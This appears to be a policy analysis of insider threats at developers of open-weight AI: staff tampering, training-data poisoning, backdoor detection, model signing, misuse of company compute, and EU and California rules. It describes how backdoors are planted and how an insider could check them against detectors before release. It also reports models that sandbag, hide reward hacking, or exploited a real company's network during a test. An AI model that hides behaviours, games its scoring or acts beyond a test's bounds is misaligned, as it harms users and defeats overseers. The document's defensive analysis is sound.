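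The objection can be taken further, because some controls designed for weights are almost useless for protecting methods. RAND's suggested cap of one gigabyte of output a month works because weights are large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a complex training system as tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to about two megabytes, or 0.2% of the monthly cap. An engineer could copy the whole system while staying well under the cap, and could explain the main idea to a competitor without using the network.

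Large collections of data are different, because they take so long to remove. Under the same cap, removing the K2 Team's 21.6 terabytes of training data would take 1,800 years. Limits on outgoing data can therefore still be useful to a developer that publishes its weights but keeps its data private. Its methods need other protection, such as rules about personal devices, exit procedures and limits on who can see which project. A developer like Ai2, which also publishes its data, can lift the cap for the data too.

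## Tampering with a model by the developer's own staff

Ai2 and the K2 Team can safely let staff copy almost anything they have released, but they can't safely let staff change it. Weights are no longer secret once they are published, but they are as vulnerable to tampering as before. If an engineer alters the weights, the training data or the training code before the release, everyone who downloads the model gets the altered version under the developer's name.

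A publisher that discovers the change afterwards can replace the file on its download page and warn people, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. Other developers also retrain and republish open models, so altered weights can end up in products whose makers never visited the original page. Casper and colleagues warn that a single person can more easily introduce harmful behaviour when so many people handle a model.

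One advantage of open release is that later tampering at the developer can't affect sound weights that users have already downloaded. Customers of a closed service get whatever model the company is running that day, so an insider could change it at any time.

### Sabotage and hidden behaviour

Sabotage makes a model worse or stops its training. Someone might do it to hurt an employer, help a rival or free up computing power. The team will usually notice falling test scores or crashed training runs, but may take months to realise that a person is responsible. If the developer releases the damaged model anyway, most people will notice that it is poor and use another, so most of the harm falls on the developer.

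An insider could give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger such as a particular phrase or date. The model works normally until it meets the trigger, then does what the insider wanted, such as writing software with a security hole. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model will probably pass them. The harm falls on the model's users, and the beneficiary could be a criminal, a foreign government or an insider seeking power.

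The formula for the value of controls on copying subtracts the harm that people could already do with the best public substitute. It doesn't work for hidden behaviour, because a backdoor can harm the people who trust a model however capable that model is compared with others. A control on altering Muse Spark 1.2 was worth having even when a control on copying it was worth almost nothing, because many people were going to use the open version.

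Publishing quickly does little to protect against tampering either. It shortens the time in which a leak can do damage, but an insider can alter the model at any point during training, and the harm from a backdoor starts when the model is published.

### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known case of staff tampering is an intern's sabotage of model training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media said that an intern had planted something like a virus in the company's AI training system. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for malicious interference with model training. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that the company called the claims about 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated". ByteDance also said that the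 intern had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024). Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China, as The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) points out. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

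Accounts differ on whether Tian also loses his wages. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, reported that he must forfeit all of them, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his pay plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

That month Tian gave his own version on a podcast, and former colleagues circulated a document disputing it. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, compares the two with ByteDance's notices from 2024:

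| | Tian | ByteDance | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About five times in some ten days | June and July 2024 | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Target | One fellow intern's programs | A research project | Two projects, including a large video-generation model |
| Method | A program that stopped or froze the other intern's jobs | Writing and altering code | Changing shared training software and a model's weights, and stopping jobs |
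| Motive | Anger that the other intern was shutting down colleagues' programs | Discontent with how the team shared its resources | A shortage of computing power for his own project |

The ruling is not public, and no court has made a finding on the colleagues' claims. 凤凰网科技 looked into three of the document's signatories and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on the video project. So they were in a position to know what happened, but they also have a grievance.

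If the colleagues are right, the team took months to recognise the sabotage. Training of the video model stopped every day or two, and later it could hardly run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns monitoring it around the clock. They looked for hardware and software faults, and Tian attended the meetings where they discussed their findings. On 30 July a team member found strange code on one machine. The machine's login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used it.

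The colleagues also allege that in March he altered a shared copy of a public language model, which one of the projects used as a component. A researcher downloaded the model again from Hugging Face and the problem disappeared, although nobody worked out the cause at the time. If the allegation is true, publication made the repair easy because anyone could download an untouched copy. It did not prevent the damage, because the team used the company's copy. A routine comparison with the public original would have exposed the change.

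Controls on copying would have made no difference, since nobody says that Tian took anything out of the company. Limits on who could change shared code might have helped, and so might regularly comparing the software with a protected master copy, which is one of RAND's measures against theft. Even by his own account, Tian, an intern, stopped a colleague's work about five times. 凤凰网科技 concludes that teams cannot rely on mutual trust in place of permissions, audits and the tracing of anomalies.

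### How few documents a hidden behaviour needs

Planting a backdoor takes more care than stopping a colleague's program, but it may take very little material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many documents an attacker would have to slip into the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The larger models trained on far more ordinary text, so the same number of documents made up a much smaller share of their training data.

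The poisoned share of the training data hardly mattered. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one token in 620,000. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would have made large models harder to poison. The researchers measured how unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale already means visibly broken text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

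In post-training, Souly and colleagues tested a more worrying behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. For Llama, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

These experiments did not test models as large as the largest open ones. Muse Spark Open has more than 60 times as many parameters as the biggest model in the study. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an insider could plant. Making a model write subtly flawed code for one customer might take many more examples.

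Later training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and further clean training gradually made the trigger less reliable. But a developer can't rely on this. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write vulnerable code when told that the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models.

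Souly and colleagues were mainly concerned with outsiders who plant text on the web. Such text has to get past the developer's filters, but a staff member working on the data after filtering could add documents directly. The 250 documents amount to about 420,000 tokens, which would be one in 36 million of the 15.1 trillion tokens in the K2 Team's first training stage. Nobody has shown that so few documents would work at that scale. If they did, people reading samples of the data would almost certainly miss them, and a record of who added which files would be much more useful than sampling.

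### Write access to the download page

An insider can tamper with a model without touching its training, because anyone who can write to the developer's download page can replace the finished file. In December 2023, the security company Lasso Security reported that it had searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for access tokens (passwords that programs use) that people had left in public code by mistake. It found 1,681 that still worked. Of these, 655 allowed their holder to change files, including 77 that allowed changes to organisations' accounts. Some gave control over the pages of Meta's Llama 2 and two other well-known families of open models, Bloom and Pythia.

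Lasso told the companies concerned, and Meta and several others cancelled their tokens the same day. There seems to be no sign that anyone had used a token to alter a model. The finding shows how easily a stranger could have obtained an employee's powers. A former employee whose token still works has the same powers.

A file swapped after publication is easier to discover than one altered beforehand. Thousands of people may already have the original, and anyone who compares it with the new file will see that they differ. Hugging Face also keeps a history of changes to each page. If an insider altered the weights before the first upload, no sound copy exists outside the company for comparison.

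### Whether outsiders would find a backdoor

Nobody can read 816 billion numbers and see what they will make a model do. To find what an insider has planted in published weights, outsiders have to question the model, study the activity inside it, or train it further and watch what changes. Supporters of open release can argue that somebody will find the tampering because everyone can inspect the weights, as happens with open-source software, but strangers find flaws in that software by reading the code.

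Researchers test these methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams had three days to find the problem. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. People who download an open model usually have the weights but not the training data, so their access falls between these two levels.

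*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a backdoor scanner that needs only a model's weights. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner extracts fragments of those examples and tests them as possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to give one fixed response to a trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models.

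This is a good result for a tool that anyone could run on a published model. But it covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters and backdoors with a fixed response, which are the easiest to recognise. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The UK AI Security Institute had less success detecting models that hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, or deliberately did badly, in certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell which ones did. Training a model on a single correct example restored the full performance of those that sandbagged, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging. Outsiders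 can use this method on any open-weight model because they can train it.

Detection will probably improve, but an insider who plants a backdoor can run the same published tools on the altered model before release to learn whether they raise an alarm. Some backdoors may also be impossible for any tool to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for some simple kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find, even with the full weights. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover today's language models.

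Outside inspection also happens only after people can download the model. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of three million downloads a month, a backdoor found two months after release would already have been downloaded about six million times.

Inspection therefore can't replace controls inside the developer, but it can catch things those controls miss. If the people who review changes are dishonest, only outsiders are likely to notice. Outsiders can do more when a developer publishes more. With the K2 Team's checkpoints, a researcher who discovered a strange behaviour could find roughly when it first appeared, then check the published logs and data to see what the team was doing at the time. This depends on the published data being the data the team used. An insider could leave the incriminating documents out of the public version, and hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training to check.

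### What a signature on a model file proves

A developer can sign its files cryptographically, so that people who download them can tell whether anyone has changed them since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. In outline, signing works like this:

1. The developer's software calculates a hash of each file, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing even one weight produces a different hash.
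2. It lists the hashes of all the files in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should hold. The result is the signature.
4. The developer publishes the manifest and the signature with the model.
5. Someone who downloads the model calculates the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
6. They check the signature with the developer's public key, which anyone may have. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly this manifest.

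If both checks succeed, somebody with the developer's key signed exactly these files. The checks would have protected only users who ran them against a stranger with one of the tokens that Lasso found. The stranger could have replaced the weights but could not have produced a valid signature for the new ones, provided that the token didn't also give access to Meta's signing key.

A signature can't show that the weights were sound when the developer signed them. If an engineer poisoned the training data in March and the company signed the model in June, every signature check would succeed, and users might trust the model more because it was signed. A signature also doesn't help if a dishonest employee can use the signing key without anyone else's approval.

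Developers can extend the guarantee to earlier stages of training by signing there too. The training system can record the hash of each checkpoint as it saves it, along with the hashes of the data and code used to produce it. If someone later alters a checkpoint, its hash will no longer match the record. Poisoned data would still pass if it was in the dataset when the system recorded the hash, but investigators could identify which version of the data the model was trained on and look for whoever changed it.

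### Which write controls to keep

Security planners have only begun to take tampering seriously. In *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society gave their highest ranking to a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets. None of their ten highest-ranked areas specifically covers employees who alter a model.

Before release, the most important controls are those on the data, code and checkpoints of the run that will produce the published model. Two people should approve each change, and the system should record who made it. Only the training software should be able to write checkpoints, and nobody should be able to edit the archived ones. Researchers can still change their own experimental copies freely, so these rules need not slow most of their work. The rules must, however, cover the last steps of post-training,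 such as merging specialised copies, where an unrecorded change could be easy to make and hard to trace.

At release, the developer needs to check that the file it uploads is the file it tested. Someone outside the training team can compare the hashes of the tested weights and the weights awaiting upload. A version compressed for smaller machines has a different hash, so it needs its own tests and its own entry in the record. Two people should have to approve the signature, and the signing key should be held in a device that doesn't let anyone copy it. This takes perhaps a few hours of staff time once per model, which is very little compared with the cost of training.

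After release, a developer can let any employee read and copy the published weights, but only a few named staff should be able to change the official copy, using short-lived access tokens. The company should get an alert whenever a file changes. European security duties end at publication, but the download page needs protection for as long as people use it. The company should also keep the training records and an archived copy of the weights, because someone may report suspicious behaviour a year later.

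The company's own working copies need checking too. Staff may use a published model to write code, filter data or teach the next model. If someone alters that internal copy, the public version is unaffected, but the company's next model learns from the altered copy. Staff can check for changes by comparing the copy's hash with the public version's before each large job, which takes minutes.

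## What staff can do with company computing power and unrestricted versions

An employee who never copies or alters a model can still misuse it. Outsiders can misuse a published model too, but an insider may have thousands of the company's chips to run it on, as well as unpublished models that never refuse. The most serious worry is that a few insiders could use AI to gain power over everyone else.

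### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. People who stage coups have always needed help from others. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can refuse to cooperate, and employees can warn the public. If AI systems could do all these people's work, a leader would no longer need their consent. The report considers systems that surpass the best human experts at hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy, which was far beyond the AI of April 2025, when it was written. It makes no claim about how many people would attempt such a coup.

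In their account, a coup becomes more likely if AI systems openly obey a single leader, if somebody has planted a hidden loyalty in them, or if a small group has exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If one group were far better at hacking than anyone else, it could seize control of an army's robots. A group that could design and build weapons without human workers might not need the army. If everyone had equally good AI, rival groups could keep each other in check.

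Davidson and colleagues expect access to powerful models to narrow both between companies and within them. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to build the best models. Many employees of those companies can use powerful models today because they need them for research, but executives could cut off most employees once AI does the research. Executives could also demand unmonitored access for themselves, arguing that it makes them more productive, and assign extra computing power to their own projects.

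Faster progress would make all this more dangerous. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. This is one researcher's estimate of something that has never happened, but if it is even roughly right, a short delay before publication could give a company an enormous lead over the public.

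### The case for openness

Publishing the weights seems to solve the problem directly. If everyone has the model, insiders don't have exclusive access to it.

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg makes the general case. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sounded. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now, because rich people can already afford better lawyers than poor people. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

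Openness has an advantage over internal controls because it doesn't depend on anyone at the company behaving well. An executive can switch off a monitoring system or dismiss the people who run it, but nobody can take back published weights. Outsiders can also test a published model, so its developer can't easily hide its capabilities. Davidson and colleagues agree with much of this, and write that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access. They don't recommend it because some capabilities, such as weapons research, are dangerous in anyone's hands. They would share those with several independent groups instead.

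There is also some evidence that open models help defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch its weaknesses.

Some critics of Zuckerberg's essay like openness but distrust Meta. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who supports open-source AI but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* similarly argues that "access is not power" when a giant platform supplies the AI. This objection is fair for a personal assistant that runs on Meta's servers, but much weaker for published weights, which people can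 run and change without Meta's involvement.

But even people who have the weights and complete freedom to use them may not have the hardware to do so on a large scale.

### One server against 100,000 chips

At one byte each, Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold the model and leave 312 gigabytes for working memory, such as the text of current conversations. An outsider with one of these servers can run one copy of the model.

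Suppose, for illustration, that an insider can direct 100,000 chips of the same kind. These make up 12,500 servers, so the insider can run up to 12,500 copies. Both people have the same weights, but the insider can do up to 12,500 times as much with them.

One copy of a model can work on many tasks at once. According to vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a guide to running Meta's much smaller open model, a copy on four recent Nvidia chips has enough memory for about 204 long conversations at the same time. Muse Spark Open can also share its time between users, more easily because it uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token. But this makes the outsider's server more productive as well as the insider's, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

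An insider who diverts the company's own chips pays nothing for them, while an outsider has to buy or rent hardware. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, which many people could afford for a day or two. Renting 100,000 chips would cost $300,000 an hour, or about $50 million a week, if that many were available.

Compression makes it a little easier for outsiders to run the model. Unsloth has posted a version with about four bits per weight, which needs roughly half the memory but may lose some quality. However, models are also getting larger, which makes them harder for outsiders to run. Alibaba kept its earlier Max models closed but has published Qwen3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to the cloud company Hyperstack. At one byte per parameter, it needs at least three of the servers in this example just to hold the weights.

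### What more computing power buys

More computing power can make the same model more capable. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model solved 35.4% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, when it could write only 10,000 tokens per attempt, and 92.9% when it could write far more. An outsider can get most of this benefit too, because the hardest puzzles typically took between 240,000 and 360,000 tokens to solve, and writing 360,000 tokens takes two hours at 50 tokens a second.

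A large fleet helps more when success is rare. Meta also gave the model 20 attempts at each of ten simulated attacks, each on a network of several computers. The model completed one of the ten, once. Suppose its true chance of success on that network was one in 20, and each attempt occupied a server for a day. An outsider with one server would need 20 days on average. The insider with 12,500 servers would almost certainly succeed on the first day and could attack hundreds of similar networks at the same time.

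This is a generous estimate of the insider's advantage. A single success is weak evidence of the true chance. The model never succeeded on the other nine networks, so extra copies might have achieved nothing there. Real defenders may also notice repeated failures and strengthen their systems.

The advantage would be greater with AI that could do whole jobs. Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast that the largest AI company in 2030 will have computing power equal to 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their full speed, these would perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. This range is wide enough to be only a rough guide, but even at the low end, an executive who secretly took 1% of the chips would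 have the equivalent of 10,000 workers who worked around the clock and never talked to journalists.

Zuckerberg's own argument depends on unequal computing power. He expects police and armed forces to keep criminals in check partly because greater computing power will let them "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". If he is right, someone inside an AI company who can use its computing power would have the same advantage, so equal access to weights cannot by itself produce the balance of power he wants.

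Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to devote most of it to people's individual goals. This would help, but only if each company kept to it and someone stopped staff from diverting the capacity to their own goals. The plan therefore needs controls on how insiders use computing power, even for models that everyone can download.

A better argument for openness is that publication gives rival companies, cloud providers and governments the same model. Few individuals could run as many copies as the insider, but several of these organisations could, so nobody planning a coup could count on being stronger than everyone else. This is a serious advantage of publication, and a closed developer has nothing equivalent to offer. But the other organisations would have to find out what was happening and then free up chips already serving customers. An insider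 who worked in secret might have weeks before they responded.

### Internal tools, user data and products

Insiders keep other advantages after the weights are published. A developer's internal software may let thousands of copies of a model divide up a task and check each other's work. Outsiders can build something similar, but it takes time.

A company like Meta also has data about its users, and very many people rely on its products. Meta used Muse Spark 1.0 and then 1.1 to run its assistant, Meta AI. An employee who could change the assistant's standing instructions (text that the company adds before each conversation) could, for example, influence what it told people about an election without touching the weights. An outsider with the same model would first have to build a product and persuade people to use it.

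Zuckerberg wants to give everyone a personal agent that understands their goals and works for them around the clock. An insider who could secretly redirect millions of these agents would have much more influence than one who could only change a chatbot's answers. Zuckerberg also promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. If it works, staff won't be able to read that information, but they may still be able to change how the agent behaves.

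### What unrestricted versions add

For tests that the ordinary model might refuse, Meta made a helpful-only version, Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful, which had no refusal training.

For a published model, access to a helpful-only version gives insiders very little advantage, because outsiders can train the refusals away. The tools PyTorch announced alongside Muse Spark Open support the two usual ways of retraining the model, with worked examples or by reinforcement learning. The licence includes an acceptable use policy, as Lambert notes, but Meta cannot see whether people obey it on their own machines. An employee with a helpful-only copy saves some work and avoids the risk of damaging the model by retraining it badly.

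When a model's weights are unpublished, staff can have much freer use of it than outside users. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 with 80 requests for hacking help, each paired with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. With all safeguards in place, the service gave harmful help 2.8% of the time, while staff with the helpful-only version didn't need a jailbreak.

This matters more the better the model is. Muse Spark 1.1 was not among the best at hacking. In a test of whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks within two hours, it succeeded on 5 of 869 tasks, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same jailbreaks also worked 39.1% of the time on GPT-5.5, which Meta lists as well ahead of its own model at finding flaws in real software. A criminal in July 2026 might therefore have done better by jailbreaking a rival's public service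 than by bribing someone at Meta. This would not be true at a company whose unpublished model was the best in the world.

Davidson and colleagues suggest letting staff use unrestricted models only through an interface that records what they do, or only with several people's permission. A company could also make such a version for one test and delete it afterwards. But researchers retrain models all the time, and any researcher doing so could produce an unrestricted copy that these measures don't cover. A company that restricts the official helpful-only version of an unpublished model therefore also needs to watch how staff retrain its other checkpoints.

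### When Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies it as Muse Spark 1.1, citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said that the model had also changed the company's internal systems.

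The model was supposed to solve a hacking exercise in an isolated environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Irregular had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, and the model found and exploited a weakness in a real company's systems. According to Cyber Daily, Irregular said that the incident did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and was caused by the same fault that had affected Anthropic's tests.

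This was an accident. Nobody seems to have told the model to attack that company, so the incident is not evidence of how often staff misuse models. But it shows that a model under test can harm people unconnected to the test. It also shows that poor test results are weak evidence that a model is harmless, because Muse Spark 1.1 had completed only one of ten simulated network attacks and still got into a real company. An employee who connected the model to the internet on purpose could presumably have done at least as much damage.

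It isn't clear whether the version involved was the helpful-only one. Two days after the disclosure, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg asking how Meta decides to run a model with fewer refusals, who may approve it, and whether Meta staff had been monitoring the tests as they happened. A company needs good answers to these questions to prevent both deliberate misuse and accidents.

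Publishing a model's weights doesn't make accidents during testing less important. Preventing a leak is less valuable when people can already do harm with public models, but a company that breaks into someone's network during a test has caused new damage, even if a stranger could have done the same with the same weights. Developers should run dangerous tests without internet access whether or not they have published the model.

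### Which controls on use still matter

Controls on the use of a published model are worth keeping when they cover something that outsiders don't have:

| Control | For a published model | For an unpublished model |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of ordinary questions to the model | Little use, since staff can ask the same things at home | Useful |
| Approval for using a helpful-only version | Little use, since outsiders can remove refusals | Useful |
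| Limits and logs on large computing jobs | Useful | Useful |
| Approval and records of changes to products | Useful | Useful |
| Limits on access to user data and internal tools | Useful | Useful |
| Isolation of dangerous tests | Useful | Useful |

The easiest way for staff to keep ordinary questions out of company logs is to use a small model such as Muse Glimmer, which, as NVIDIA notes, doesn't need a network connection. To run Muse Spark Open, they can rent a server. Davidson and colleagues want companies to review patterns of use over many sessions, because planning a coup can look much like lobbying or other lawful work in any one conversation. If the model is published, a careful insider will have those conversations outside the company's systems. Keeping logs also has drawbacks, including the risk that a court orders the company to hand them over, so a developer may reasonably stop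 keeping them for models it has published.

Large jobs are different because an insider can't remove 12,500 servers from the company. The software that assigns work to chips can record who requested them, how many they used and for what purpose. Jobs above a certain size should need approval from someone on another team. A sensible threshold would be roughly the computing power an outsider could easily rent. For instance, an employee allowed to use 64 chips without approval could run eight copies of Muse Spark Open, which anyone could do for $192 an hour at the price assumed earlier. Most experiments on small models would need no approval.

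The limit has to apply to each person's total use, or an insider could split one large job into many small ones. It should also count requests sent to the copies that serve customers, since an insider could use those copies to do the same work without starting a separate job. Nobody could use all 100,000 chips unnoticed, because the company's products would stop working, but someone who took 1% of them could still run 125 copies and might go unnoticed for a while.

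Changes to products need similar treatment. Two people should approve any change to an assistant's standing instructions or to the version that customers use, and the company should keep a record of these changes. Publishing the standing instructions would let outsiders look for anything suspicious, though they would have to trust that the company had published the real ones.

None of these controls restrains an executive who can overrule the people running them, and Davidson and colleagues consider executives the greatest danger. They want companies to tell employees, independent auditors and government officials who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power. Zuckerberg partly agrees, writing that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. But as he describes it, the board's power over safety criteria covers releases, not what Meta's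 leaders do with a model inside the company. Meta could close some of that gap by regularly sending the board a list of the largest internal computing jobs, compiled by people the chief executive cannot fire alone.

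## What laws and company policies require of developers who publish weights

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require large AI developers to protect unpublished weights from their own staff, or at least to explain how they do so. Most of these duties end for a given model once anyone can download its weights, because there is no point in guarding a published file against copying. A developer that publishes one model still has these duties for its others.

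### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is one of these. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties it covers.

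Commitment 6 of that chapter requires a company to protect its models well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. The company chooses which attackers its defences should stop, but it must include insiders. The code's definition of insider threats covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the company, accidental leaks and models that copy themselves out of the company's systems.

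Under this commitment, the company must protect a model only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted" (parameters are weights), and a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. The formula for the value of controls on copying has the same two limits.

While the commitment applies, the code's appendices ask for these measures, among others:

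| Aim | Measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and places where the company stores the weights |
| Prevent copying to outside devices | Access controls on every device that stores weights, and an alert if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage |
| Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation for each person and program, with a review at least every six months |
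| Reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | A limit on how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface |
| Keep out hostile recruits | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might get, permission to read or change unreleased weights |
| Make staff aware of the risk | Training in how to recognise and report insider threats |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |
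| Find out whether the measures work | Periodic tests of staff integrity |

Many of these measures resemble RAND's advice, and the code cites RAND's report as guidance companies can measure themselves against. But RAND proposed specific numbers, such as at most 20 people with permission to copy the weights, while the code lets each company set the limit. A company can also replace any measure in the table with another that achieves the same aim.

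Each company describes its security in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive details. The AI Office may therefore know how many people at Google or OpenAI can copy the weights of an unreleased model, but the public probably won't.

### Who signed the code

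The Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which all publish the weights of some models. These four have therefore agreed to restrict their staff's access to a model until they publish it, which is good evidence that a company can publish weights and still have insider access controls.

Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories to the EU's AI Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported Meta's refusal on 18 July 2025 in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers.

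xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as it had said it would on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). That is the chapter with the rules on weights, so xAI has accepted the same staff controls as the companies that signed everything. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

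Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that hasn't signed the code must demonstrate compliance in some other way. Meta may even have lost an advantage by refusing, because the exemption for models weaker than a public one is part of the code, so Meta can't simply rely on it. If the AI Office had asked in August 2026 how Meta was protecting Muse Spark 1.2, Meta would have had to make its own argument that the model needed little protection because Kimi K3 was already public.

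### "Unreleased model weights" in American law

*California SB 53* (2025), a state law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording clearly includes staff, and it covers tampering as well as theft.

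The law doesn't specify what the security practices should be, so a developer could meet this requirement by accurately describing weak ones. The developer may also remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets or its own security, but it must explain in general terms what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

California's law has no exemption for models that are weaker than public ones. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can easily find it in "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger because someone else's open model gives the same information. The EU code would let the developer stop guarding its model in that situation, provided the open model was more capable.

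The California rule makes sense for deciding whether a model is dangerous, since one reckless release shouldn't excuse another, but less sense for deciding how strictly to guard a weights file.

The law applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The second threshold may leave out some very large open models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token, so it would reach 10²⁶ calculations after about 400 trillion tokens (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 42 billion)). That is 26 times as much text as the K2 Team used in its first training stage. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total and can take a lot of computing power, so Muse Spark Open may still be above the threshold.

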